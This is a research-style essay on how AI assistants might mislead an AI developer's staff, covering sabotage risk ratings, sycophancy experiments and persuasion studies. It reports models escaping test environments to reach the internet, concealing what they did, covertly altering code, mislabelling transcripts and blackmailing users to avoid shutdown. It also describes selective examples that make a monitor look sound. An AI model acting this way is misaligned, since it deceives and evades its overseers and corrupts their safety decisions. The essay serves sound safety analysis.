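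There is a case for separating bad aims from honest errors. Searching for bad aims will not uncover an honest error, and a company that combined the two in one rating could not tell from it whether it needed better-behaved models or more accurate ones. The drawback is that nobody may be adding up the risk from honest errors. The sum above is the same whatever the model's motive, and Bowkis and colleagues locate much of the danger in research that no model is trying to spoil. The "very low" ratings from February and April also cover different things.

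thezvi passes on a further objection, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. A model could be careless when it sets up other agents or trains a new model, and the result could be misaligned even though the careless model was not. On the August definitions, the carelessness would be a failure of ability, and only what followed from it would be misalignment. Mowshowitz himself complains that the report concentrates on intentional harm and so misses the incidental kind, such as the corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline in the events that led to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He may overstate this. The definitions that he paraphrases count harm from misaligned behaviour whether or not the model intends it. His complaint fits the list of pathways better, since most of them sound like the work of a saboteur.

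In April, Anthropic also left out the two pathways that depend on outside use, one at other developers and one in governments, because only selected customers could use Mythos Preview. The current list then had no pathway about decisions for four months, until Anthropic restored both in August.

Anthropic also made a smaller change to its wording. In February, it wrote that the harm it feared would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. In the corresponding passage in April, it wrote only that the impact "would be higher". The change may be only editorial, but it came in a report on a model that Anthropic was using more autonomously than any before it.

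### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was considerably more capable than those models, and Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous at that level of capability, but judged that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The rating was still "very low" in June, when Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary had mistakenly given the risk as "low".

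In August the rating did become "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It said that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating, and that it had changed the rating because it was less certain. Claude's review of the report, printed in the report itself, disclosed that senior staff had argued on both sides.

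Even if the arguments are accepted, they may not support the older rating of "very low". In August, Anthropic divided the risk into parts and gave a "low" rating to the part that covers misalignment engineered on purpose, for example by corrupting the training data. As thezvi points out, the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" whatever the other arguments showed. He would lean towards "medium".

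He also doubts that the three labels have strict definitions. Without them, it is hard to say whether an added risk of 0.04 percentage points is "low" or "very low", and a small change in the staff's confidence can move the rating a whole step. In August, Anthropic broke the risk down much as the sum above does, into the probability that misaligned behaviour occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition and helps only if somebody can estimate the terms.

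Anthropic also retroactively changed a February rating in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web attributes the change to filters against bioweapons misuse that had been off for eleven months on the company's human feedback platforms. thezvi counts the change against the misalignment rating, but it bears on misalignment only indirectly. The reassuring original rating had left out an entire source of risk, and Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about had become more likely.

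### Whether a model would try

Anthropic's main evidence that its models have no dangerous long-term aims is that it has used them heavily and seen no sign of such aims. In April the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have hidden such aims reliably over so much use, particularly when the stakes were high. Its researchers had also trained misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model.

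Anthropic gave both arguments less weight for Mythos Preview because the capability gap between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, and because the deliberately misaligned models were of the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 generation. The company also concedes that a model might in principle avoid doing anything noticeable for many months so as not to risk getting caught. It considers this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen some warning from intermediate failures.

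An aim that affects a model's behaviour only in certain situations is harder to rule out. In August, Anthropic called severe misalignment across a wide range of inputs very unlikely, but it was less confident about the kind that depends on context. One possible reason is that a random sample of conversations can easily miss rare situations. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, would recognise any attempt to mislead someone, and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations contain one. But if the model would misbehave only when someone asks for advice on a release, and only 1 conversation in 10,000 includes such a request, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none of these conversations. The review can therefore reveal very little about the few exchanges on which a safety decision depends.

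It would be an odd coincidence if a model misbehaved by accident in just those exchanges. In April, Anthropic considered such coincidences the main risk from context-dependent misalignment: the situation that triggers the bad behaviour also gives the model an opportunity to do something consequential. The company expected them to be rare, but possible.

The cybersecurity incidents also weaken the argument from experience. Anthropic began a large-scale review of its own cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic identified three incidents in which a model had reached the internet, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have done so. That rate is low, about 1 run in 47,000, but the company had not noticed any of the three at the time, and thezvi asks why it should be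 confident of noticing something worse.

The models' goals in these incidents are more reassuring. An assessment Anthropic published in September looks closely at one transcript, in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. There was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic calls this behavior misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given.

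That fits what the company reported in April: Mythos Preview would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they had done. None of this looks like a plan to influence the developer's future decisions. In safety research, though, a strong drive to finish the task might be enough to mislead the developer without any such plan. A model that has to produce a convincing result, and that sometimes hides how it got past an obstacle, can give its developer a false picture of a safeguard.

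The closest experimental evidence comes from four case studies published in summer 2026 by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations. In high-stakes simulations, leading models acting as autonomous agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards, and coached whistleblowers. The work follows an earlier study in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

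The mislabelled transcripts are most relevant to a developer, because its staff rely partly on models to sort and grade such records. Coaching a whistleblower is closer to steering in the ordinary sense, because the model acts by influencing what a person decides to do. It also suggests that an unintended aim need not be selfish. A model that objected to a release might exaggerate a danger, which would make its developer too cautious about a safe model. The damage would be smaller, but the staff would still be basing their decision on a false belief that their assistant had given them.

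Simulations of this kind can show that a model will do something under some conditions, but not how likely an attempt is in ordinary use, which is needed for the added-risk sum. Researchers choose revealing scenarios, and these may seldom resemble a working day. The behaviour also may not come from a stable aim. Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail in the earlier experiments was rooted in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and that later training had not sufficiently suppressed it. If so, the model may have been following a pattern that the situation triggered. This makes a campaign over many months less likely, since the model would have to keep the same aim from one conversation to the next. It is less reassuring about a single report on a single test, because the circumstances of that test could trigger the same pattern.

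## Experiments on flattering and agreeable assistants

Sycophancy is much easier to study than sabotage, because researchers can give people a chatbot, vary how agreeable it is and measure how their beliefs change. But the participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public or students, and none were judging the safety of an AI model.

### How true examples can mislead

An assistant that chooses its examples to suit the user can mislead without a single false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out the mathematics. They imagine a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The user has seen some data, *d₀*, makes a guess, *g*, about what explains it, and tells the assistant. The assistant supplies a new piece of data, *d₁*, and the user revises the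 probability of each hypothesis *h*:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The user updates their belief in each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the new data. An unbiased assistant ignores the user's guess and draws its examples from the real world, so over many examples the user comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts the real data. A sycophantic assistant draws its examples from p(d | g), the distribution of data d that would be expected if the guess g were right. The user treats these examples as independent evidence, although the assistant based them on the guess.

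Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a monitor is sound or faulty. About 90% of a sound monitor's logs look normal, compared with 60% of a faulty one's. She starts out 50% confident that the monitor is sound, guesses that it is, and asks the assistant for an example log. A normal log is 1.5 times as likely to come from a sound monitor as from a faulty one (0.9/0.6), so seeing one would raise her confidence to 60%. An odd log is a quarter as likely (0.1/0.4) and would lower it to 20%.

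The assistant picks logs as if the monitor were sound, so nine times in ten she sees a normal one. On average, her belief moves to:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

A colleague who also starts at 50%, but guesses that the monitor is faulty, gets logs that match his guess. His belief that the monitor is sound moves on average to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%. The average of the two people's beliefs is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief stays the same in general, provided people choose each guess in proportion to how probable they think it is. As a group, they have learned nothing about the monitor, but each person is now more confident in their own guess.

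The gap widens quickly. After nine normal logs and one odd one, the researcher's odds that the monitor is sound are 1.5⁹ × 0.25, or about 9.6 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the monitor is faulty, ten randomly chosen logs would typically include four odd ones, which would have lowered her estimate to about 4%. Every log was real and her arithmetic was correct, but she wrongly assumed that the assistant had not selected the logs to fit her guess. If she had known that it would show her the same logs whether or not the monitor was sound, she would have ignored them and stayed at 50%.

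Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

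| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People who used the unmodified model did about as badly as those whose model was told to confirm their guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but their loss of confidence suggests they could tell something was wrong. In a fifth group, the assistant praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. This hints that the choice of examples hurt performance more than the praise did.

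The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Batista and Griffiths's planned comparison, between the confirming and contradicting assistants, found no statistically significant difference in discovery. The fivefold gap between the unmodified model and the random list came from an exploratory analysis. Random sequences also worked better than deliberate contradiction, which is odd. One possible reason is that a sequence chosen to contradict "goes up by two", such as 2-8-14, still goes up, whereas a random one can rule out several wrong guesses at once.

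The puzzle took about five minutes and had low stakes. Participants had only the evidence the assistant gave them, whereas a developer's staff can usually open the logs themselves.

### Advice about quarrels

Much everyday sycophancy is plain approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the community had decided that the poster did. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

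They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or faulted them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more "in the right", a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the two imagined-dispute experiments were larger, at 62% and 43% for feeling in the right and 28% and 21% for willingness to make amends.

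People liked the chatbot that had this effect on them. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' (2025) preprint of the same title, participants in the live chats rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted its competence 8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed. Participants called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical one, so they did not seem to think of its answers as flattery.

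In one of the imagined disputes, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Neither a warm tone nor a label identifying the adviser as an AI significantly changed participants' judgments. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An assistant could similarly endorse a test result by never mentioning the other explanation.

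These numbers are hard to interpret because the comparison model was critical rather than neutral. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of the preference for the flattering model may be a dislike of being condemned. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a neutral assistant, and two of its studies also include a challenging one. Cheng and colleagues also did not establish who was right in the real conflicts, so becoming surer was not necessarily a mistake.

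### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

A smaller experiment used a task closer to a developer's work, with errors that were easy to measure. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two training scripts, each with four planted mistakes. Each student used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions for one script and a chatbot that tended to correct them for the other.

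Students using the corrective chatbot closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the faulty model and a fully repaired one. Those using the agreeable chatbot closed 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked the two chatbots misguided questions about equally often and relied on them to a similar extent. But they spent about 47% of their working time acting on unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. The agreeable chatbot endorsed one student's mistaken idea and supplied irrelevant code, which the student spent several exchanges trying to get running. The student explained, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

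Bo and colleagues also had students rate their confidence in 12 statements about each script, before and after using the chatbot. The agreeable chatbot did not significantly change how many of their beliefs were correct. But the corrective chatbot made students less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one left that confidence largely intact.

The design probably exaggerates the difference between the two chatbots. Bo and colleagues prompted one to be sycophantic, and a separate model that knew the planted mistakes told both what each student had misunderstood. An assistant looking at a new safety result has no source that already knows the mistakes.

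The researchers also encouraged students to share their own hypotheses with the chatbots. In pilot tests, people who asked open-ended questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed little about their beliefs. This gave the chatbots little to agree with, so the two behaved alike.

### Whether people notice

Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to agreement. Another five noticed some other difference, such as formatting, and 12 noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, but gave the corrective one more credit for alternative ideas. Some noticed that the agreeable chatbot had worked less well for them and blamed their own questions.

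People can recognise sycophancy when asked to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. Bo's students, however, were trying to fix a bug and had no reason to think about whether the chatbot was sycophantic.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because so many users complained about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions among ChatGPT users, about 9% of which raised serious concerns about sycophancy. Some users considered the model's praise worthless because the model would validate anything, while others found the validation helpful. People who discuss sycophancy online have already noticed it, so these discussions cannot be used to estimate how many users never notice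 it.

Subtler agreement may be very hard to notice. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. They then started new conversations in which the user preferred the opposite answer. The models switched to the user's preferred answer in 5% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and more capable models switched less often.

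Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise flipped answers from their text alone. Given one flipped answer and one that had not changed, the best detector picked out the flipped one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the newest OpenAI model in the study, every detector performed close to chance. The task was harder than spotting ordinary flattery because the researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference. But a reviewer at an AI developer may also have only the text to go on if a colleague pastes an assistant's paragraph into a draft report without the question that prompted it.

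### Whether choices change

A plainly sycophantic chatbot can still improve people's decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then made their choice either after talking to a chatbot or without doing so.

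The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. But it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. It also made participants slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

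Sycophancy did have an effect. When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the chatbot to be even more agreeable, talking to it no longer brought people detectably closer together than having no conversation. They think the ordinary chatbot brought people closer because its useful information outweighed its bias.

This seems to contradict the result of the number puzzle, in which an unmodified model left people more confident in a wrong answer. The most likely reason for the difference is that the puzzle's participants depended on the assistant for all their new evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants already had a full description of the task, so a chatbot could help by mentioning something they had overlooked, even if it gave more points for their view than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared the chatbot with no advice, whereas the puzzle experiment compared the assistant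 with an unbiased source of examples. A developer's staff might be better off with a sycophantic assistant than with nobody to consult, but worse off than with a frank colleague.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, while Cheng's participants preferred a flattering model to one that condemned them. These results are compatible, since people may like about as much agreement as today's models already provide.

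However, averages over 30 tasks are a poor guide to any single decision, and in one task the chatbot pushed people significantly further apart. The chatbot also raised people's confidence by similar amounts on tasks with a correct answer and on matters of preference, where nobody could check whether the extra confidence was justified.

### Tests that leave out the user

Most research on sycophancy does not measure anyone's decisions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers detect sycophancy and found five main methods, such as giving the model a description of the user or asking "Are you sure?". None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the model's behaviour, so they recommend a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", for results that involve no human judgment. More recent experiments have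 partly addressed this criticism by including people, but it still matters because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot would have looked harmful on a test that counted only its one-sided arguments.

The same criticism applies to the evidence on agents, which developers' staff increasingly use for long tasks with many rounds of feedback. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine and then sent scripted replies. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers. When the script contradicted the model's answer, right or wrong, the models gave up a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%.

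Jittham concludes that feedback loops amplify sycophancy, but the reported figures are inconsistent. With only two possible answers, the changes in the models' answers should have reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The models were also older and had no tools or long task to plan. The experiment does show that a model may change its answer just because somebody questions it. It is still unknown whether working as an agent makes this worse.

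### Asking about a favourable safety result

Suppose a researcher at a developer runs a new model through 100 scenarios that tempt it to lie, and it is honest in all of them. In 20 of the transcripts, which she has not yet read, the model's reasoning suggests that it recognised the test. She tells her AI assistant that the result looks solid and asks whether it is sound.

An assistant that behaved like the unmodified model in the number puzzle would show her transcripts that support her view. It might quote five real transcripts in which the new model is honest and gives no sign of recognising a test. Five picked at random would include at least one of the suspicious ones about 68% of the time. She would probably feel more confident afterwards and, if she reacted like Cheng's participants, might consider the assistant's opinion impartial.

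Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest a version with a better outcome, in which the assistant praises the result but mentions that models sometimes recognise tests. If she had not thought of that, the one sentence might be enough to make her check the transcripts. If she instead asks whether the assistant is sure and it withdraws its approval, she learns little, because it might have done the same even if the result were sound.

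Her situation differs from the experiments in ways that could help or hurt. She knows far more about her subject than Bo's students knew about theirs, so she should have fewer misconceptions for an assistant to endorse, though expertise may not protect people from misleading help. She also has more at stake, because she may have designed the scenarios herself and a release may depend on the result.

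Participants in the experiments decided alone, whereas her colleagues may review her work before anyone relies on it. The review would be most useful if they started with the transcripts. If they read only her summary and the five examples, the same selection would mislead them too. If a colleague doubted the result and asked the same assistant, they might get the opposite answer, and the disagreement would at least reveal the problem.

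Staff at AI developers also know about sycophancy, and some measure it for a living. The evidence that familiarity helps is mixed. In Bo's experiment, the agreeable chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots heavily, but those students were no better at noticing its sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings, but that regarding flattery as a drawback of AI tools made no significant difference. Several of Bo's students treated an upbeat tone as a warning sign. That would not have helped Cheng's participants, whose judgments shifted just as much when the reply sounded like a machine. It also would not help a researcher whose assistant had stopped complimenting her but still chose examples to fit her guess.

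## Experiments on persuasion and AI-assisted writing

A sycophantic assistant strengthens a view that its user already holds. Persuasion can also win over someone who leaned the other way or had no opinion. Researchers have studied persuasion in conversations, where a model argues for a position, and in writing tasks, where a model suggests what to write next. Of these experiments, the writing tasks are the most similar to drafting a safety policy or a model specification.

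### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was either a model or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

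The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On average, they moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did, and they outperformed every group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
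| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy statements themselves, and the best debater won £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

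A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The unrestricted models made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the restriction changed the length and pace of the messages too, so it does not prove that the claims themselves made the unrestricted models more persuasive.

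In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. Models can therefore change people's actions as well as their survey answers, though far less is at stake in donating up to £1 than in launching a product.

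These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

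The fading of persuasive effects may give a developer little protection. A manager could read an assistant's argument on Monday and approve a release on Thursday, and the model would stay on the market long after the manager had forgotten the argument.

### Many claims, some of them false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive, using experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. They instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information about the individual participant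 added only about 0.4 points.

Differences in training after pretraining could matter more than differences in size. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in pretraining would add about 1.6 points. There was a 3.5-point difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different training after pretraining.

The researchers also selected for persuasion directly. They trained one model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked the one it scored highest. This method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of a much larger commercial model. A developer might unintentionally produce a weaker version of the same effect, since ordinary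 training on people's ratings also rewards answers that convince the raters.

Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

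False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another training method, which taught models to imitate successful conversations, made them about 5 points more accurate without noticeably changing their persuasiveness. A plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that a model told to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones. If so, developers may be able to make a persuasive model more accurate, but doing so would not necessarily make it less persuasive.

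In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

A developer's staff would also have some trouble checking an assistant's claims, if only for lack of time. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds. Suppose an assistant makes 37 claims about a test result and seven are wrong, which is close to the average error rate in the 2025 experiments. An evaluation lead who spent five minutes checking each claim would need about three hours. If she checked only five at random, she would have roughly a one in three chance of finding no mistakes, and would probably then trust the other 32.

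### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In the writing experiments, the model does not try to win an argument with anyone. It only suggests how a sentence might continue.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that suggestions from an AI writing assistant can change a writer's opinion on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others used an editor in which GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested text to continue their writing whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model favour one side.

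People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good for society, and those whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Opinions also differed in a survey after the task, in which 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unassisted writers.

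This happened only partly because people accepted suggestions to save effort. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the model. The assistant had its largest effect on posts that people finished in under 160 seconds, but it also had a clear effect on those that took four to six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. When the suggestions supported their view, 10% of participants disagreed that they were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed their view.

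Jakesch and colleagues tested only one topic and did not ask participants for their opinions before they wrote. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, addressed both problems in later work with 2,582 people (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In their first experiment, participants wrote about standardised testing in education. Biased suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments in a list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who did not accept any suggested words.

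In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and used four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with AI assistance again shifted towards the model's side, while those of the control group did not.

The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others right after they finished. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to help, because similar ones have worked against misinformation. The result suggests that staff at an AI developer may not be protected much by their general knowledge that models can be biased. However, the warnings did not identify which suggestions were slanted, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need an intervention at the moment they see a suggestion. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape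 views on social issues*, her colleague Mor Naaman says he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

### How a suggestion takes hold

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an AI assistant's suggestions as they write. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggested point, and built on it if they did, instead of searching their memory for a point to make. Topics that the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for words the writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could always edit the result.

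An employee at an AI developer might use an AI assistant to draft a rule for what the company does if a monitor misses its target. She types "If the catch rate is below 95%, the company will" and is about to add "delay the release" when the assistant suggests "review the result before deciding whether to release".

She might accept the suggestion because it is convenient and still think the release should wait. In that case the suggestion has changed the text but not her judgment. She may correct the text when she rereads the draft, but if she doesn't, her colleagues will follow the weaker rule.

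She might also reject the suggestion and write "delay the release", but still come to feel that a review would be reasonable. Some of Williams-Ceci's participants changed their opinions in a similar way, without accepting any of the model's words. Someone who compared the policy with the assistant's suggestions would find no sign of influence. The influence might only show months later, when a colleague proposes an exception and she does not object.

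Or she might accept the wording and then come to believe it. Psychologists have several explanations for this. People may infer their opinions from what they have written, or adjust their opinions to match it. Writing about one side may also make its arguments easier to recall. A simpler possibility is that the suggestions contain good arguments the writer had not thought of.

The last explanation probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Jakesch's participants differed from unassisted writers from the first sentence of their posts, before a series of arguments could have gradually persuaded them, and Williams-Ceci's list of the same arguments had less effect than the suggestions did. But neither team designed its experiments to separate the explanations. If suggestions work mainly by supplying new arguments, they should have little effect on a safety researcher who already knows those arguments,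 but if they work mainly through the act of writing, her expertise may help her less.

The format also matters, because staff may ask an assistant for a complete draft instead of accepting suggestions phrase by phrase. Reading a complete draft is more like reading Williams-Ceci's list of arguments, so it may affect beliefs less than phrase-by-phrase suggestions do. But the employee would start from the assistant's choice of topics and might never write down her own.

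### From one session to months of daily use

Most participants in these experiments used the model for a few minutes at a time, whereas a developer's staff may use one all day for months. It is tempting to multiply the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations, but this quickly gives absurd results. In the 2025 persuasion study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Suppose one conversation shifts a belief by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives each month. With one such conversation a month, the total shift after each one would rise towards:

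10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

The same reasoning applied to daily conversations gives more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. The effects must level off at some point, but nobody has measured where. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

The shifts would also have to be in the same direction to add up. If an assistant overstated a danger one day and understated it the next, months of use might leave its user's judgment roughly where it started. Consistent shifts are more likely to come from a motivated model, or from an error that recurs because training built it into the model.

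Participants in the conversation experiments were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that models may not have the same advantage over a persuader whom the audience already knows and trusts. That would help a colleague who objects to the assistant's conclusion. But an employee whose assistant has fixed her code every day for months may have come to trust the assistant too.

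The models in these experiments had instructions to take a side, which a workplace assistant normally would not. In early trials, Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's opinion instead of its assigned one when the writer argued strongly for the other side, so they had to add a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, an assistant will probably give an employee with firm views suggestions that agree with her, which is closer to sycophancy than to persuasion. An employee who has not yet formed a view, perhaps because she is writing a rule for a danger the company has never faced, is more likely to be influenced by whatever the assistant suggests first.

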